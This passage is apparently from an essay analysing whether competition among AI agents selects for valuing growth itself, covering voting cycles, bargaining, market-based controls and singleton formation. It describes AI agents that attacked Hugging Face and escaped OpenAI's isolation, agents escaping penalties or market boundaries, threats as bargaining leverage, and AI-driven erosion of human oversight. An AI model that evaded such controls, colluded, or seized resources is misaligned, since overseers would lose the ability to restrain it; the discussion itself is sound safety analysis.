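Some goals, such as helping people who are alive now, can't be achieved 500 periods from now. An impatient agent won't wait either. With growth of 10 per cent a period, saving makes sense only if the agent values something next period at more than about 91 per cent of the same thing today.

However, an early need keeps shrinking a group's share only if it keeps slowing the group's growth. Suppose the artists want to preserve a forest that contains a tenth of their starting resources. They set it aside once and reinvest the rest, so they grow at the same rate as the builders from a slightly smaller base, and their share stays at about 47 per cent. Leaving the Earth alone might be a similar one-time loss for an agent that was settling a galaxy.

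Protecting a goal can keep slowing an agent's growth. Artists who send out colonies must check that each one still cares about art, while an agent that is happy for any successor to spread can skip the checks and try riskier designs. If the checks lower growth from 10 to 9 per cent, the careful artists fall behind as fast as the ones who spent their income, but if growth drops only to 9.99 per cent, they still have about 49 per cent of the total after 500 periods.

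A handicap this small would need tens of thousands of periods to become serious, and growth can't continue that long. An agent that started with a single atom and grew by 10 per cent a period would need all the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, in fewer than 2,000 periods. By then the artists would still have about 45 per cent. Competition could continue through war or theft after growth stopped, and the handicap from checking would matter for as long as that competition lasted.

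An agent that postpones its goal must also be able to commit to returning to it. A group of people who saved for 500 generations would probably forget what they were saving for. A software agent might still have the goal, but it would need some way to stop competing. If the artists stopped growing and spent all their income while the builders kept growing, the builders would be nearly 14,000 times larger after another 100 periods. Both groups might prefer to stop together, but neither can safely stop first unless it can trust the other or defend what it has.

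If the race never ends, artists gain nothing from the patient strategy, because they would postpone art forever. At some point they will start spending resources on art and lose ground to builders, who value growth for its own sake and so have no reason to stop.

The strategy also assumes that rivals respond only to what an agent does. The agents in Miller and colleagues' paper can see and respond to one another's goals, so an agent that is waiting to make paperclips can't win trust by acting like a loyal ally.

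### When growth would become an end

Rivalry is therefore most likely to select for agents that value expansion for its own sake when the competition has no foreseeable end, goals vary and pass to successors, and every other goal keeps slowing its owner's growth. Competition must also reward agents more for spreading than for getting along with their neighbours. Hanson's frontier comes closest to this, because colonists there gain by arriving first and have little to do with one another. Where agents can inspect each other's goals and punish those they fear, competition could instead favour loyalty or a desire for revenge.

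Even under these conditions, an agent that starts with another goal need not change it. It may instead lose its share to agents that wanted growth from the start. The paperclip maker might choose to make itself want growth for its own sake if that was the only way to keep up, but by its own standard the change is worthwhile only if it leads to more paperclips.

A secure singleton avoids much of this competitive pressure. It can choose when to stop saving resources and start making paperclips, because no rival will overtake it. It can reserve stars for later use and take the time to check its successors thoroughly. No outsider is strong enough to make it prove its loyalty. If it valued growth for its own sake from the start, it would keep that goal too, since nothing outside it would select against it.

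Competitive pressure could return if the singleton had colonies too far away to supervise. They might develop different goals and start racing one another, which is how Hanson's frontier begins. The singleton might also expect to meet an equal one day. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that became the most powerful agent in the solar system might consider what its treatment of life on Earth would reveal about its goals to other powerful agents it met later.

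## A society of agents compared with a single agent

A singleton becomes a society if its colonies develop separate goals and no agent controls all the others. A society could also exist from the start if many companies and governments built capable AI systems at about the same time. A society's goals are harder to define than a single agent's, because the society as a whole may have no consistent ranking of outcomes even when every member has consistent goals.

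### Three agents that vote in a circle

Suppose three agents share a star system and decide by majority vote whether to expand to other stars, preserve what they have, or shut their machines down.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler | Expand | Preserve | Stop |
| Caretaker | Preserve | Stop | Expand |
| Finisher | Stop | Expand | Preserve |

The finisher thinks the machines have done their job and should stop, but if they have to keep running, it would rather they grew than stood idle. Each ranking makes sense on its own. But the settler and the finisher vote for expanding over preserving, the settler and the caretaker vote for preserving over stopping, and the caretaker and the finisher vote for stopping over expanding. No utility function can represent this society's preferences, because it would have to give "expand" a higher number than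 "preserve", "preserve" a higher number than "stop", and "stop" a higher number than "expand".

The society's choice then depends on the order of the votes. If the agents first choose between expanding and preserving, and then put the winner against stopping, they stop. If they first choose between preserving and stopping, and then put the winner against expanding, they expand. The option introduced last always wins, so an agent that loved growth would try to control the order of the votes. If the agents could keep reopening the question, they might cycle through the three options forever, like Omohundro's traveller between three cities.

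They could avoid the circle by adding up utilities instead of counting votes. Suppose each agent gives 10 to its first choice, 5 to its second and 0 to its third, so that every option scores 15. Doubling all the settler's numbers doesn't change what the settler would choose, but it gives expanding the highest total, 25. Doubling the finisher's numbers instead gives stopping the highest total. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) points out that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents. He calls the case for treating any system of rational agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak".

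Many societies would have no such circle. If the finisher preferred preserving to expanding, preserving would beat both alternatives. More generally, if agents disagree only about how much growth is best, and each likes an amount less the further it is from its favourite, a majority will settle on the amount the middle agent wants. Such a society would have a point at which it had enough if the middle agent had one and the majority could make the settler follow the decision.

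### Groups with aims of their own

Some groups are organized to act as one agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group agent such as a corporation may have beliefs and motives distinct from its members'. AI systems could form such groups too.

A group's decision can differ from what its members think. In one example, three agents run a company whose policy is to expand whenever it has enough energy, the site is safe and the neighbours have agreed.

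| | Enough energy? | Safe site? | Neighbours agree? | Expand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members oppose expansion, but if the company votes on each condition separately and then applies its policy, it expands. If it voted on expansion directly, it would refuse, but that decision would contradict its own answers about energy, safety and the neighbours. A group that always reasons from its official views will sometimes do what every member thinks is a mistake.

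These members disagree about facts, but a group can also have a goal that none of its members shares. Investors might set up an automated company to grow as fast as possible because each of them wants dividends to spend on something else. Growth is only a means for every investor, and it is also a means for the company if someone would change the objective once growth stopped producing dividends. If nobody could change it, the company would keep pursuing growth anyway, as Mill's miser does with money, and growth could fairly be called its final goal.

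### A bargain with an agent that has enough

Members of a society can keep separate goals and still divide resources by agreement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies an idea from economics, that trade can benefit both sides, to power struggles between agents with different values. The gains can be very large when one agent is easy to satisfy.

Suppose one agent values resources in proportion to how much it has, so all the stars within reach are worth 1 to it and half are worth 0.5. A second agent wants to run one big simulation and is fully satisfied with 1 per cent of the stars.

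| Arrangement | Value to the first agent | Value to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| The first takes 99 per cent and the second 1 per cent | 0.99 | 1 |
| An even lottery decides which becomes the singleton | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both agents do far better from the split than from a fight. The first agent would prefer to fight for everything only if its chance of winning were above 99 per cent, and even then the second could offer better terms. Suppose the first agent's chance is 99.5 per cent, and the second agent's satisfaction rises evenly from 0 to 1 as its share rises to 1 per cent of the stars. If the second accepts 0.4 per cent of the stars, its satisfaction is 0.4, compared with the 0.005 it could expect from a fight. The first gets 99.6 per cent of the stars, compared with an expected 99.5 per cent. The terms of a bargain therefore depend heavily on what each side could get without one.

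Two agents have less to offer each other if both value resources in proportion to the amount they have. An even split is worth 0.5 to each, the same as an even chance of getting everything, so the main benefit of agreeing is avoiding the damage of a war. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how groups with different values might share the future, describes an exception. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might use the same resources to create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

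Agents with similar goals may gain less from trade than agents with different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other. Two agents that each valued their *own* growth would be like Annie and Bob, because neither would gain anything from a star that belonged to the other. If they both valued growth wherever it occurred, they would have no reason to fight.

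Threats can undo even a good bargain. The first agent might threaten to fill a few star systems with something the second hates unless the second hands over half of its 1 per cent. If the second agent gives in, it is left with 0.5, no better than it could expect from the lottery. If it refuses and the first carries out the threat, it may end up worse off than if the first had never existed. Forethought warns that carrying out threats could destroy most of what some agents value, even if it takes only a small share of resources.

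Enforcement matters because the two agents may not stay equally strong. Once the first agent has 99 per cent of the stars, it can probably take the rest, which would raise the value it gets from 0.99 to 1. Forethought hopes that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Such contracts would require either an enforcer stronger than the first agent or a change in the first agent's goals that the second agent could verify, like the changes Miller and colleagues describe.

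Both agents may also want the same thing. If the second agent's 1 per cent has to include the Sun, and the first values the Sun above everything else, an offer of distant galaxies won't help. Agreement may get harder over time, because an agent that seemed easy to satisfy when it signed could later want the stars. While it is poor, it may care mostly about things it soon has enough of, but Forethought suggests that great wealth could shift its attention to the things whose value to it falls most slowly as it gets more of them.

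Bargains of this kind give the most resources to whoever is hardest to satisfy. If 99 agents each need only 0.01 per cent of the stars, and one agent wants as many as possible, that agent can give the others all they need and keep just over 99 per cent. A society could therefore expand almost without limit even if hardly any of its members valued expansion. The result would be different if the 99 cared what happened to the other stars, for example if they wanted most of the galaxy left wild.

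### Where the goals and the restraints would be

In Drexler's model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, superintelligence would come from many systems that each perform particular tasks, such as translating, designing a bridge or criticizing someone else's design. People would supply the broad goals, and each service would be restrained mainly by limits on its task's scope, duration and use of resources. Drexler thinks that strong optimization can make such a system safer, because it removes abilities that use resources without helping with the task. An efficient translation system, for example, can't plan a route.

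A service doesn't need to expand its own abilities, because its developers do that. The developers may also be AI services, but each works on a limited task. The whole system could still grow enormously, but the growth would come from people ordering more from it. Drexler also expects competing services to check one another. A client who distrusts one adviser can ask a rival, which isn't possible when a single agent controls every source of advice.

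Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that evolutionary pressure could produce one by accident. He argues that designers can easily prevent collusion, for example by using fixed programs that can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. But separate tasks do little to restrain systems that can plan and communicate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't fixed programs, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate them failed.

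Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start from a society of more independent agents. They think that general intelligence at the human level may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth assigned the work and wrote the summary. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to align each agent separately, but they would place many of the restraints in the market where the agents trade. These include:

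- a verified identity that links each agent to a legal owner
- deposits that agents lose if they behave dangerously
- automatic halts when activity grows too fast
- taxes on agents that accumulate excessive computing power

Several of these measures would limit expansion without an operator needing to know whether the agent wanted growth as an end or as a means. For example, an agent that created new agents too quickly, or a group that monopolized computing power, could trigger a quota.

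For these controls to work, the market would have to stay partly separate from the rest of the world. But much of its economic value would come from affecting that world, and every connection to it is also a possible way out of the market. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fully open market of this kind amounts to AI agents taking part in the human economy. They worry that careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they admit that risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

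*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) relies least on what agents want. It assumes that an agent may have acquired goals its developers never intended, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. It proposes to keep training agents to behave well, but to add a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In one version, an agent that breaks the rules goes from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can earn back its active status. Software compares the agents' recorded actions with a list of forbidden ones and imposes the penalties.

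The idea is to make obedience pay. If u(a) is what an agent gets from action a, and S(a) is the penalty for that action, the agent's new payoff is:

u′(a) = u(a) − S(a)

Suppose two agents each decide whether to expand or hold steady. If both hold, each gets 5. If only one expands, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both expand, each gets 3. Whatever the other does, each agent gets 3 more by expanding than by holding, so both expand and end up with 3 instead of 5. Any penalty above 3 for expanding would make holding steady the better choice for both.

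This works only if the system catches offenders and can punish them enough to deter them. If it catches half of them, the penalty has to be above 6. A fine can't take more than the agent has within the system's reach, and a suspension works only on an agent that can't escape it. If an agent values resources in proportion to their quantity and has a fair chance of escaping to settle a galaxy, the gain could exceed any penalty. Institutions of this kind could restrain many agents that want growth for its own sake, as long as none came close to being able to overpower the rest.

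### Growth that nobody wants

A society of agents may drift even if every agent obeys the rules. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes companies that automate their management, then their engineering, to keep up with competitors. Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its own industry, and eventually the companies trade mainly with one another and need no people. People receive so many cheap goods that they struggle to prove any harm until the companies have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

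Critch retells the story with engineering automated first, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. The ending is the same, because competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going whichever agent carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Giving every agent a strong aversion to human extinction would help, but he thinks reducing the competitive pressure is probably also necessary.

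*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose their ability to correct such a drift. Economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies and states could grow without meeting human needs, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters.

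This worry applies to the restraints that Tomašev, Pierucci and their colleagues propose, because somebody has to set the taxes and penalties and keep them in force. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of their money on influencing law and public opinion. In the example of the two agents, the penalty for expanding might slowly fall from 4 to 2, and both would start expanding again even though their goals hadn't changed.

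How far this would go is uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect companies with strict human oversight to lose out, while Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. How much oversight hurts a company depends largely on the decision. A company loses almost nothing if its board takes a week to approve a ten-year plan, but it may lose a great deal if someone has to approve every trade. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

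If the worry is right, a society could expand without limit even if every member valued growth only as a means. A single agent with the same goals could stop when further growth no longer helped. The members of a society might all see that it no longer helped but carry on because, like the artists and the builders, none of them could safely stop first. An outsider would find it hard to tell this society from an agent that wanted growth for its own sake, unless someone gave the members a reliable way to stop together, which they would take.

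### How a society becomes one agent

One reliable way to stop together is to form a singleton. Bostrom thought in 2005 that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, though he called this an open question. He gave several reasons:

- People have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations, and the trend may continue.
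- Better surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier.
- A group with a decisive lead in AI or another powerful technology could stop others from catching up.
- Support for a singleton may grow if people need one to prevent arms races or a wasteful rush to colonize space, as in Hanson's model.

He adds that a disaster could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

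The historical trend is weaker evidence than the other reasons. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom himself mentions that cryptography could make central control harder. But AI agents may unite more easily than states do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of the same model, which would reduce conflict among them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone asking them to, although they had similar tasks.

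The singleton's goals would depend on how it formed. If one agent conquered the others, the singleton would have that agent's goals. Hendrycks and Hanson give reasons to think that a long struggle would favour agents that expand, though such an agent might want growth only as a means. If the singleton formed by treaty, it might pursue a mixture of its founders' goals, like the alliance between the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker. Even if most of the founders were easy to satisfy, the mixture could leave nearly all the stars to one founder whose goals had no limit.

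### How one agent becomes a society

*God Hates Singletons*, an article in the politics and technology magazine *Palladium*, argues that no singleton could last. It claims that minds and states hold together only while they work against outside resistance. A singleton has no outside enemy, so its parts would start competing with one another.

The essay gives two further reasons. The first is that a set of values rests on assumptions about the world, and an agent that succeeds in changing the world undermines those assumptions. For example, liberty was a clear idea to Americans in the 18th century and is much less clear now. The second is that an agent that does many things needs specialized parts, and these acquire interests of their own. If the agent can't tell whether heavy industry or something closer to living ecosystems is the better basis for its technology, it may have to build both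 and compare them. Each then needs land, energy and defenders, and the two interfere with each other.

The argument about specialized parts is more serious because it doesn't require anyone to change their final goals. Two departments that both want paperclips can still fight over a power station if each believes it would make better use of it. But the essay's evidence comes almost entirely from humans and their institutions. A general may want promotion, a pension and a place in history, whereas a software department might want only paperclips and give up the power station if the evidence showed that the other department would use it better. Christiano's worry about processes that multiply inside a large mind is a reason to doubt that every department would keep wanting only paperclips.

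Palladium also appeals to mathematics. Researchers had hoped to design agents that could prove they would keep their goals and cooperate with their copies, but ran into results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. These results make guarantees hard to get, but they don't show that an agent will lose its goals or stop cooperating with its copies. Gödel proved that a consistent system of a certain kind can't prove its own consistency, even though it is consistent. Similarly, an agent might keep one goal for a million years without being able to prove that it would.

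Distance could divide an agent even if its design were sound. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a part on the far side that asked for instructions would wait 200,000 years for an answer. It would have to act on its own judgement, which would come to depend on things the rest of the agent hadn't yet heard about. The expansion of the universe could eventually carry some parts out of contact altogether. Bostrom allows for many singletons in one universe if they are too far apart to affect one another, so an agent that expanded far enough might become several agents.

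Whether the separated parts of an agent would become rivals depends on the goal they started with. If they all want paperclips to exist, no matter where, they may duplicate work or disagree about what counts as a paperclip, but each still gains when another succeeds. If the original agent wanted *its own* growth, an exact copy might want growth for itself rather than for the original. The two would then compete for the stars between them, even though their programs were identical. The agent could avoid this by counting every copy's growth as its own. Otherwise it would have reason to send out only machines too simple to have goals, and it might expand more slowly than a paperclip maker that trusted its copies.

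An agent that valued its own autonomy as an end in itself would have similar trouble, because each copy would value not being under anyone else's control, including the original's.
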